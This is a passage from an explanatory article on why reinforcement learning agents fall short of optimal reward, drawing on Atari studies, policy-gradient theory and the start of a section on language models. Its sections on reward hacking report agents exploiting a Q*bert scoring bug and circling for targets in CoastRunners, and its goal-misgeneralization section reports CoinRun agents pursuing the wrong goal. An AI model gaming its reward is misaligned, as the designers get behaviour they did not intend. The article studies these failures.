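In other failures, the agent did miss reward. In Kangaroo, it collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. In Bank Heist, it spent the whole game collecting a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed levels. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while picking it up lets the player fly for longer. People know what fuel is for, but the agent kept shooting the containers and soon ran out.

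The hardest games combine long delays with many ways to die. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested agents on ten games where progress has been slow. They used sticky actions and trained for 200 million frames. Their agent, Wayfarer, reached a median of 69% of the human tester's score and a mean of 54%. In five games, the tester scored at least as high as every agent. In *Pitfall!*, no agent earned a positive return.

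The new result shows that these games can still be hard for agents with less training, even though Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 in 2020. It doesn't mean that agents have got worse, because Agent57's 18,756 points in Pitfall! came after 500 times as much training.

Wayfarer explores by learning options, skills that last many steps. A network assigns each screen a set of numbers that change slowly as the agent plays. Two rooms joined by a single ladder, for example, tend to get quite different numbers. For each number, the agent learns one skill that raises it and another that lowers it. These skills tend to carry the agent between parts of the game that random play rarely connects.

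In Private Eye, Wayfarer learned a skill that led it through streets, parks and secret passages to a gun it needed for the case. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correct decisions in sequence, and Wayfarer could do it after 6% of its training. In Pitfall!, it learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes, but never turned those skills into a positive score.

### Measuring the true optimum on 155 tasks

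Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables for 155 tasks that give the best possible score in each, whereas a world record shows only that a score is possible. DQN found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 117 of the tasks, and PPO did so in 95. Both algorithms failed in 36 tasks.

PPO did much better on tasks where the best actions also had the highest values under random play. To explain this pattern, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses its actions one at a time:

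1. From the current state, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with those actions and then continue at random, and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move to the next state and start again.

GORP has no neural network. Because these tasks involve no chance, its finished policy can be a fixed list of actions.

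Suppose a task lasts T steps and offers A actions at each step. GORP makes T decisions, and for each one it tries all Aᵏ sequences of k actions, m times each, in episodes of T steps. It therefore needs T²Aᵏm steps of experience.

A larger k makes the algorithm look further ahead, and a larger m makes its averages more accurate. The effective horizon combines the two costs in one number. For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon H is then the smallest value, over all k, of

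k + log_A(mₖ).

With the best choice of k and m, GORP needs T²A^H steps. Exhaustive search needs on the order of A^T steps, so a task is much easier if H is much smaller than T.

In the two-room game from the first section, T and A are both 2. With k = 1 and m = 1, GORP tries each door in room A once. The left door earns 1 point, and the right door earns 10 or 0 depending on a random choice in room B. GORP picks the right door half the time, and it always picks the correct door in room B. Its success rate of one half just meets the definition's threshold, so H = 1 + log₂(1) = 1.

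Now suppose that each room has 20 doors. In room A, one door earns 1 point, one leads to room B and the rest earn nothing. In room B, only one door earns the 10 points. Random play from room B averages half a point, so with k = 1 GORP usually picks the door that earns 1 point, and no value of m gets it to a 50% success rate. With k = 2, it tries all 400 pairs of doors and is certain to find the winning pair. The effective horizon is now 2, the full length of the game.

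The difference is larger in longer games. If only one sequence of T actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T, and random exploration is very unlikely to find that sequence unless the game is short. If every correct action earns a point, H stays roughly constant however long the game lasts, even if the agent receives all the points at the end. A long delay therefore isn't enough to make a task hard, because good actions can still raise the average result of the random play that follows them.

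In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. At one point in the first 50 steps, moving up has a value of 0.136 under random play, compared with 0.118 for waiting and 0.116 for moving down. Under optimal play, the values are 5, 4 and 4. Random play hardly ever gets the chicken across, but the best action still has the highest value. For these 50 steps, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both found an optimal policy within 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case formula allows for about 10²⁵.

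On the tasks each algorithm solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. With a suitable cut-off, the prediction also correctly identified whether an algorithm would solve a task in 86% of cases. Predictions of how much training would speed up with extra rewards for partial progress were less accurate, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

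Laidlaw and colleagues also ran GORP on full-length, deterministic versions of seven Atari games. It scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games, and higher than one of them in three more. Nobody knows the best possible score for these full games, but it is at least as high as the score GORP reached with a fixed list of actions. At least one of the two deep agents therefore fell short of the best possible score in five of the seven games.

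With more than 5 million steps of training, PPO might have solved some of the 60 tasks it failed. In a short task with no randomness, an agent can memorise a sequence of actions, so PPO's successes don't show that its network would choose well in similar states it had never met. The effective horizon doesn't account for this ability to generalise, which is one of the main reasons for using a network.

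### Do agents learn from their best games?

PPO could have failed on those tasks because it explored poorly or because it didn't learn from its good episodes. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate these causes by comparing each agent with its own best experience. This comparison measures the last of the three pieces of the optimality gap.

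In a deterministic task, Berseth uses the best episode the agent produced, because replaying its actions would earn the same return. In tasks that involve chance, he uses the average return of the top 5% of episodes, either from all of training or from the agent's recent experience. The recent version is fairer to an agent that has discarded its older data.

To compare tasks, he divides the gap by the agent's possible improvement over its untrained policy:

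(best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − untrained policy).

If the best episodes average 80 points, the trained policy averages 40 and the untrained policy averages 10, the result is (80 − 40)/(80 − 10), or 57%. A result of 0% would mean that the trained policy's average score matched that of the best episodes.

Berseth trained PPO and DQN agents on full Atari games, simplified versions called MinAtar, a survival game called Craftax and simulated robots, running each experiment four times. Overall, the agents' best experience was two to three times as good as the policy they learned. On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the whole Atari benchmark, both algorithms performed only a little over 30% as well as their best experience.

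The gap varied a lot between tasks. It was small for HalfCheetah, where standard algorithms easily learn to make a simulated two-legged robot run. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned policy's score stayed near zero even though the agent produced many episodes with much higher scores. More training generally didn't close the gap.

DQN had higher average scores than PPO on Atari-5, but PPO came closer to its own recent best. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than it would help DQN, which was already failing to use much of the good experience it had.

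### How much of that gap is luck?

Luck can greatly inflate the average score of an agent's top 5% of episodes. Suppose a fully trained agent averages 100 points, and its scores vary by chance in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. Its top 5% of episodes will average about 203 points. By this measure, its best experience is about twice as good as its policy, although the agent may have nothing left to learn.

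Berseth used deterministic versions of Space Invaders and Breakout from MinAtar, where the same actions always produce the same result, to rule out lucky events in the game as the reason for the best episode's score. The best single episode scored higher than the top 5% average, which scored higher than the learned policy. The agents had therefore found sequences of actions that reliably earned more than their policies did.

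In MinAtar Breakout, much of the gap between DQN's score and its top 5% average came from random exploration rather than poor learning. DQN takes occasional random actions during training, and one wrong move can lose the ball. When Berseth turned the random actions off, DQN's score came close to that average. For PPO on HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge, however, always taking the policy's preferred action made the results worse.

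The factor of two to three is best read as an upper estimate of how much agents fail to learn from their own experience. Results from the deterministic games show that the failure is real, but those games are small, and luck could explain much more of the difference in games that involve chance.

### Exploration bonuses and larger networks

If agents already waste good experience, helping them find more of it may bring limited gains. Berseth tested this by adding random network distillation (RND), which gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus increases with the prediction error.

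RND improved the agents' returns, but it also widened the gap between their best experience and their learned policy in Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders and Craftax. Berseth takes this as evidence that better exploration makes the learning problem harder.

The gap may also be wider for other reasons. An agent with a bonus trains for both the game's points and novelty, so it has some reason not to repeat its highest-scoring episode. It also tries a wider range of behaviour, which raises its top 5% relative to its average even if it learns equally well from each episode.

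Larger networks had a similar effect. When Berseth replaced DQN's usual three-layer network with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network designed for recognising images, the gap grew in the Atari games Battle Zone and Name This Game. The top 5% of recent episodes were almost as good as the top 5% of all time, so DQN still had the good episodes in memory and could train on them.

On HalfCheetah, Berseth trained PPO with networks at six depths, from 4 to 256 layers, and the gap tended to grow with depth. A one-layer network had shown almost no gap. Adding layers should raise the architecture ceiling, or at least not lower it by much, since a larger network can usually compute whatever a smaller one can. But it can also make the network harder to train. If an agent already fails to make full use of its best experience, adding layers may therefore make its policy worse even while raising the ceiling.

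However, more experience can help even without more network updates. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN with ten copies of the game running at once, which gave it about six times as many frames for the same number of updates. Its score rose from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix and from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders. A lack of varied experience had limited the agent's scores in those games, so exploration still matters despite Berseth's results.

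### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Berseth's measure shows that an agent has failed to learn from good experience, but not why. He cites two earlier papers on how networks cope with data that keeps changing, as an agent's data does when its behaviour improves.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) describes the tendency of a network to fit its early experience so closely that it learns too little from better experience later. DQN and similar agents store their experience and train on it repeatedly, but at first they have only a small amount, most of it from clumsy play. Once this has happened, a fresh network could learn more from the same stored episodes. Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset part of the network from time to time and keep the stored experience.

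The other is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Dohare and colleagues (2024). Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things, and long training on changing data can reduce it regardless of what the network learned first. For example, many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every state, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then no longer affect the network's output, so training stops adjusting them. This leaves the network with less capacity to learn from a newly discovered high-scoring episode. Dohare and colleagues restore some of that capacity by continually resetting a few of the least useful units.

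Either problem could produce the pattern in Berseth's results, where the agent has good episodes in memory but more training doesn't close the gap. He didn't test which was responsible. Either would also make it misleading to judge an agent's limits by where its scores level off, because a newly initialized network might learn more from the same data.

Other researchers have tried to make large networks easier to train by adding normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a steady range. Berseth notes that such work often only recovers the performance lost by making the network larger. His 256-layer experiment gives reason not to expect depth to close the gap without such changes.

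Wayfarer's skills are another way to make better use of experience. Lintunen and Machado found that after 100 million frames, the full agent's median score was 2.5 times that of a version without skills, and its mean score was 21% higher. They also tested a version that used the skills to explore but didn't learn when each skill would be useful. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall.

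This suggests that the skills help the agent both explore and learn from what it finds. Reaching the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 actions but only a handful of skills, so the agent has far fewer decisions to credit when the reward arrives. Lintunen and Machado didn't compare Wayfarer with its own best episodes, so it's unknown how much this affects Berseth's gap. They say that keeping the network plastic is one of the main ways to improve the agent.

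## Score glitches and shortcuts: which tricks training finds and which it misses

Berseth's agents often failed to repeat good episodes they had already played. Agents also miss some high scores because they never come across them. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who denied that agents maximise reward imagined a glitch in StarCraft II that gives AlphaStar a million points for performing 300 exact actions. An optimal policy would use the glitch in every game. But training updates an agent only on what it has done, so the glitch can't affect the policy until the agent happens to perform the whole sequence.

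### The chance of finding a glitch

If the agent takes each correct action with the same probability q, it completes the 300-action sequence with probability q³⁰⁰. That is about 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ if q is 0.5, 1 in 53 trillion if q is 0.9, and 1 in 20 if q is 0.99. The agent therefore has a realistic chance only if it already takes the correct action almost every time. AlphaStar probably wouldn't, because it started from human games and training penalized it for straying from them.

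The size of the reward makes little difference. With q at 0.5, the glitch adds about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ points to the agent's expected return. A small reward for the first few actions would help far more, because the agent could learn those actions and then search for the rest from there.

In a footnote, the commenter suggested that AlphaStar might settle on its existing strategies so fast that it could miss the glitch even if training never ended. The commenter hadn't checked the mathematics, but this is mathematically possible.

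Let p_t be the chance that the agent finds the trick in episode t if it hasn't found it before. The chance of missing it in every episode is the product

(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If no p_t equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the p_t have a finite sum. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the p_t, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the p_t from some episode onwards add up to less than a half, so an agent that has missed the trick until then has a better than even chance of missing it forever.

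If p_t = 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ, the chance of finding the trick starts at 1% and shrinks by a hundredth of itself every episode. These chances sum to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and the product of the (1 − p_t) terms is about 0.37, so more than a third of such agents never find the trick, however long they train. If the chance instead stays at 1%, the sum is infinite and every agent eventually finds the trick. About 37% still haven't found it after 100 episodes, but only 1 in 23,000 haven't after 1,000.

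The agent may still take a very long time to find the trick. If p_t is 0.01/t, counting from t = 1, the sum is infinite but grows so slowly that the agent needs roughly 10³⁰ episodes for an even chance of finding it.

### How a policy locks in

Whether p_t shrinks fast enough to have a finite sum depends on the learning algorithm. The simplest task that shows this is a two-armed bandit. In each episode, the agent pulls one arm and collects the reward. The better arm gives 2 points and the worse arm gives 1.

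Most policy networks turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two arms, a single number θ is enough, and the agent pulls the better arm with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The expected return is 2p + (1 − p). Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, raise the return by moving θ in the direction of its slope, which is

p(1 − p) × (2 − 1).

The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. It always points towards the better arm, yet learning almost stops when the agent nearly always chooses the worse one. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs about 1,100 updates to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.01, and about 100,000 from p = 0.0001.

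Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope for tasks with many states. For the score of action a in state s, it is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking that action than from following its policy. If any of the three is close to zero, the agent learns almost nothing about the action. For the last actions of the StarCraft glitch, d(s) is practically zero because the agent never gets that far. For the first actions, the advantage is practically zero because the agent wouldn't go on to complete the sequence.

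### When policy gradients are sure to reach the optimum, and how slowly

Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a softmax policy reaches the optimum in the limit under four conditions. The policy must have a separate score for every action in every state, the algorithm must know the exact gradient, episodes must have some chance of starting in any given state, and the step size must be small enough.

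The researchers leave open whether the starting condition is necessary, but one of their examples shows what can happen without it. The agent starts at one end of a chain of H + 2 states, the only reward is at the other end, and each state offers four actions. If H = 600 and the policy gives the correct action a probability below a quarter in every state, the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy falls at least 75 points short of the optimum. An algorithm that stops when the slope is close to zero would stop there. The task isn't especially hard, since other exploration methods solve it in a reasonable time.

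A StarCraft match also starts at the beginning, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find the glitch. Zahavy and colleagues got around a similar problem in chess by starting some of AlphaZero's training games from the middle of a puzzle's solution.

Even under all the theorem's conditions, convergence can take absurdly long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct tasks with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. The algorithm knows the exact slope, starts from a policy that treats all actions equally, and can begin an episode in any state. It still needs at least about

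|S|^(2^(c/(1−γ))) / η

updates to get within 0.07 of the optimum on average, where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size and c is a constant.

The delay comes from a chain of key states. Ignoring constant factors, the number of updates needed to learn each one is at least the number needed for the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one takes 1,000 updates, the key state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take at least about 5.6 million and 13 billion. The researchers designed these tasks as worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary tasks are this slow.

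### Pulling the wrong arm forever

A variant called natural policy gradient avoids the slowdown by dividing the slope by p(1 − p). In the bandit, θ then rises by the same amount at every update, so p climbs from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 93 updates instead of 100,000.

But that calculation assumes the algorithm has access to the rewards of both arms. A real agent observes only the reward of the arm it has just pulled. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that natural policy gradient can then pull the worse arm forever.

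Suppose the agent starts with a 27% chance of pulling the better arm and uses a step size of 1. The worse arm gives a reward of 1 point, and because that reward is positive, each pull makes the agent more likely to pull the same arm again. The chance of trying the better arm falls to 8.6% after one pull of the worse arm, 3.0% after two, 1.1% after three and 0.4% after four. These chances have a finite sum, so the agent may never try the better arm, and the probability of that is about 64%.

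Smaller steps make the algorithm less likely to get stuck on a worse option. In an equivalent bandit, Chung and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times with each of three step sizes. It got stuck on the worse arm in 5% of runs with the smallest step, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

With plain policy gradient, by contrast, the chance of trying the better arm is still about 1% after 100 pulls of the worse one from the same start, and it keeps falling roughly like 1/t. Since 1/t has an infinite sum, the agent is certain to try the better arm again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) builds a general test on this by measuring how fast the probability of choosing any other action falls when an algorithm is fed the same action over and over. If repeating some inferior action makes that probability fall faster than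 any rate close to 1/t, the algorithm can't be certain of reaching the optimum.

Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms that learn from their own choices and commit to good and bad actions equally fast, any algorithm that converges faster than 1/t sometimes ends up with the wrong action.

PPO grew out of natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why PPO's results depend so much on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. They recommend training several times and keeping the best result. If each run has a 22% chance of getting stuck, the chance that five independent runs all get stuck is about 1 in 2,000.

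Unlike the algorithm in these proofs, PPO usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the reward before updating. With a baseline of 1.5 in the bandit, the worse arm's 1 point counts as −0.5, so pulling that arm makes the agent less likely to pull it again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the optimum in bandits with fixed rewards if the baseline is the policy's own expected return.

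Some baselines can leave an agent stuck on a suboptimal choice. Chung and colleagues tried the baseline that makes updates least noisy in a bandit whose three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0. This baseline can fall below 0.7, and the agent can then lock in to the second-best arm. Real agents settle for less in a similar way, because a decent reward keeps reinforcing the behavior that earned it.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that plain policy gradient reaches the best arm of a bandit at any constant learning rate, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to some policies in which actions share parameters, as they do in a network. Reaching the best arm can still take a very long time. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a problem where gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 short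 of the optimum for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions.

Researchers are still looking for a fix. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) replaces softmax with other functions that leave fewer flat regions far from the solution. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep softmax but give more weight to good actions to which the policy assigned low probability. They prove that their method reaches the optimum in bandits and in tasks small enough for a table. The proof doesn't extend to networks with shared parameters, for which they give a counterexample. In a test with such a network, however, their method recovered from bad starts faster than the standard method.

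When there is more than one agent, following even the exact gradient can lead them away from the best outcome. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example with two cooperating agents that each choose between a and b. They earn more if both choose a than if both choose b, but if both start with a strong preference for b, the gradient moves them further towards b.

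Almost all of this theory concerns tabular problems and bandits, so we can't use it to estimate how often a large network locks in. But it does settle the commenter's conjecture. Some policy gradient algorithms have a positive chance of never finding a better action, while others are certain to find it but may take impractically long. Forcing the agent to keep trying every action would prevent permanent lock-in, but it wouldn't make a sequence of 300 exact actions any easier to find.

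### Reward hacking and the bug in Q\*bert

Agents do find some glitches. Using one to score is a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well on a proxy reward, the one the designers wrote down, and badly on the true reward, which captures what they wanted. It also cites Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one, as judged by the true reward. By that definition, a reward can be hackable even if no agent ever hacks it, as with the imagined StarCraft glitch.

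An agent that hacks its reward may still get far less than the maximum possible under the reward as written, so it is worth checking in each case whether the hack brought the agent closer to that maximum.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which doesn't calculate a gradient. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and has each copy play one game. It then combines the changes from the 50 best copies to get the next network. Each copy keeps its altered weights for a whole game, so it can behave differently from the others throughout, instead of taking an occasional random action.

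In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. One trained network finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know about the bug even after decades of play.

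The reward was the game score, and the bug brought the network much closer to the maximum. The best of three five-hour training runs averaged 263,242 points, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the others. But the best network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games. Nearly a million points was possible in a game, so it still fell more than 700,000 points short on average.

The training method may partly explain this, because it uses the ranking of scores and ignores their size. Its formula gives the best copy in a round about 8% of the total weight, whether it wins by ten points or by a million. A single lucky discovery therefore changes the network only slightly, and the trick lasts only if copies that can repeat it keep finishing near the top.

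Another Q\*bert network stopped completing the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it to its death. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy gave it enough points to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This is also reward hacking, and it presumably scored higher than the network's earlier strategy. But the bug made far higher scores possible, so this network was still far from optimal.

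In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the same method missed much simpler ways to score. Most runs produced a network that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an easy local optimum, meaning that small changes to the network don't improve the score. Surfacing for air is obvious to a person, and even the developers didn't know about the Q\*bert bug, so how obvious a trick is to people seems to be a poor guide to whether training will find it. The agent has to be able to reach the trick by steps that each improve its score, or come across it by luck.

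### The boat that went in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

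The agent failed completely as a racer, but OpenAI reports that circling scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The agent was therefore closer to the optimum of its written reward than a perfect conventional racer would have been. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that the reward for targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Nobody has shown that this circle was the best one, so the agent may still have had an optimality gap.

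DeepMind notes that a reward for partial progress can change the optimal policy unless it is potential-based, meaning that it depends on the change in some measure of progress. For example, the designers could give the boat 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the finish and take away 1 point for every metre it moves further away. The boat then earns nothing overall for driving in a full circle, because it ends up where it started.

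The Q\*bert and CoastRunners examples are famous partly because the agents behaved strangely, so they don't show how often training finds such tricks. People also notice a hack only after some agent or player has found it, and nobody can count the glitches that every agent and player missed.

It isn't always clear whether an odd habit is reward hacking or a failure to find more reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo from monkeys, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. According to Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, punching earns more points than climbing up to the baby, so staying at the bottom would be close to optimal. Toromanoff and colleagues had treated an agent's never leaving the first level as missed reward. Which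 view is right depends on how many points the later levels offer. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their agents completed the level.

### A coin that was always in the same place

In other cases, the reward function exactly matches what the designers want and the agent earns nearly all of the reward, but through a shortcut that works only under training conditions.

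Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In tests, they put it in random places.

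The agent reliably reached the coin in the training levels. In the test levels it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles competently. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new conditions but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

In every training level, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same return, so an agent following either rule can be optimal there, and training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. Which rule the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and "go right" was apparently easier.

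Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at finding it in the tests. If an agent that always runs right still hits half of the moved coins, it loses an average of 5 points in those 2% of levels, which is 0.1 points per level overall, or 1% of the maximum. In CoinRun, PPO responded to a difference of about that size. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins in the rest of the level too.

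Variety helped less in a maze where the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in tests, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can be almost optimal in training if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. This resembles the argument about rings in Go. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest shortfall on any level instead of maximising its average return. In the CoinRun example, the average shortfall is only 0.1 points but the largest is the full 10, so the new objective gives the agent a strong incentive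 to find the coin. In experiments, this training reduced the problem but did not always remove it.

### What was the CoinRun agent after?

The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases.

PPO also trains a value function, called the critic, and uses its estimates to improve the policy. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. They were highest when the agent was touching the wall, yet the agent went straight through it. So in these tests the agent maximised neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

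In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each key it collected could open one chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which showed what it had already collected.

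Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization differs from hacking a badly written reward. The CoastRunners boat scored well on its flawed reward, while the CoinRun agent scored badly in tests on a reward that described the task correctly. Goal misgeneralization also differs from settling for a lower score, as the Seaquest networks did. Those networks were already missing points in training, but a test of the CoinRun agent on its training levels would have shown almost no gap.

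### Pong without watching the ball

In Atari's Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by watching the opponent's paddle.

They discovered this by building agents whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. In one position, the tree chose based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers.

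To find out whether ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut, the team made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both kinds of agent's scores fell to the level of random play. Earlier checks of the deep agents had not revealed the problem. These checks used importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, and the maps had marked the ball and both paddles, as if the agents were playing sensibly.

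*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a similar result in its own version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often scored the full 21 points. Against a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random play.

A Pong agent can have little or no optimality gap in the game it trained on and still be useless in a slightly different one. Its network may nevertheless be capable of playing properly. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their readable agents, the agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

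### Making the games easier

If an agent fails in a harder version of a game, the extra difficulty may be the reason. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making games easier. Their collection of modified games, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory as it runs. In one version of Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can walk across the road. In a version of Pong, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent.

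About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the altered version had a different maze. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. Even IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more.

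Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is plausible for Pong, where the change removes a specific cue. In other games, scores could have dropped just because the network had never seen such a screen, for example one with an object in a different colour. Agents that worked from a list of objects instead of the raw picture were largely unaffected by colour changes, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores.

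The comparison also favours the human players in some ways. The researchers chose the 15 altered games because most agents did worse in them, so the results don't show how often a typical change would make agents do worse. People played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and they already knew that stationary cars are harmless. The agents had no chance to learn from the altered version.

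IMPALA still averaged more than the expert human score across a wider set of altered games, so an agent can still play well after a large drop in score. But *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster, easily modified set of Atari-style games, still lists generalisation as a central challenge and cites the failures on easier games as evidence.

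## Language models: where gains from reinforcement learning level off

The Atari agents started from random weights and had to discover every rewarding sequence of actions themselves. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on enormous amounts of human text, so some of its answers are already good. Its scores usually rise fast at first, then level off, often well short of a perfect score. Researchers disagree about whether this limit comes from the starting model or the reinforcement learning method.

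### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a finished answer. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in human text. This step, called pretraining, produces a base model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a maths problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

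Much of this research uses an algorithm called GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65.

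If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens mostly on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn.

### What pretraining does for exploration

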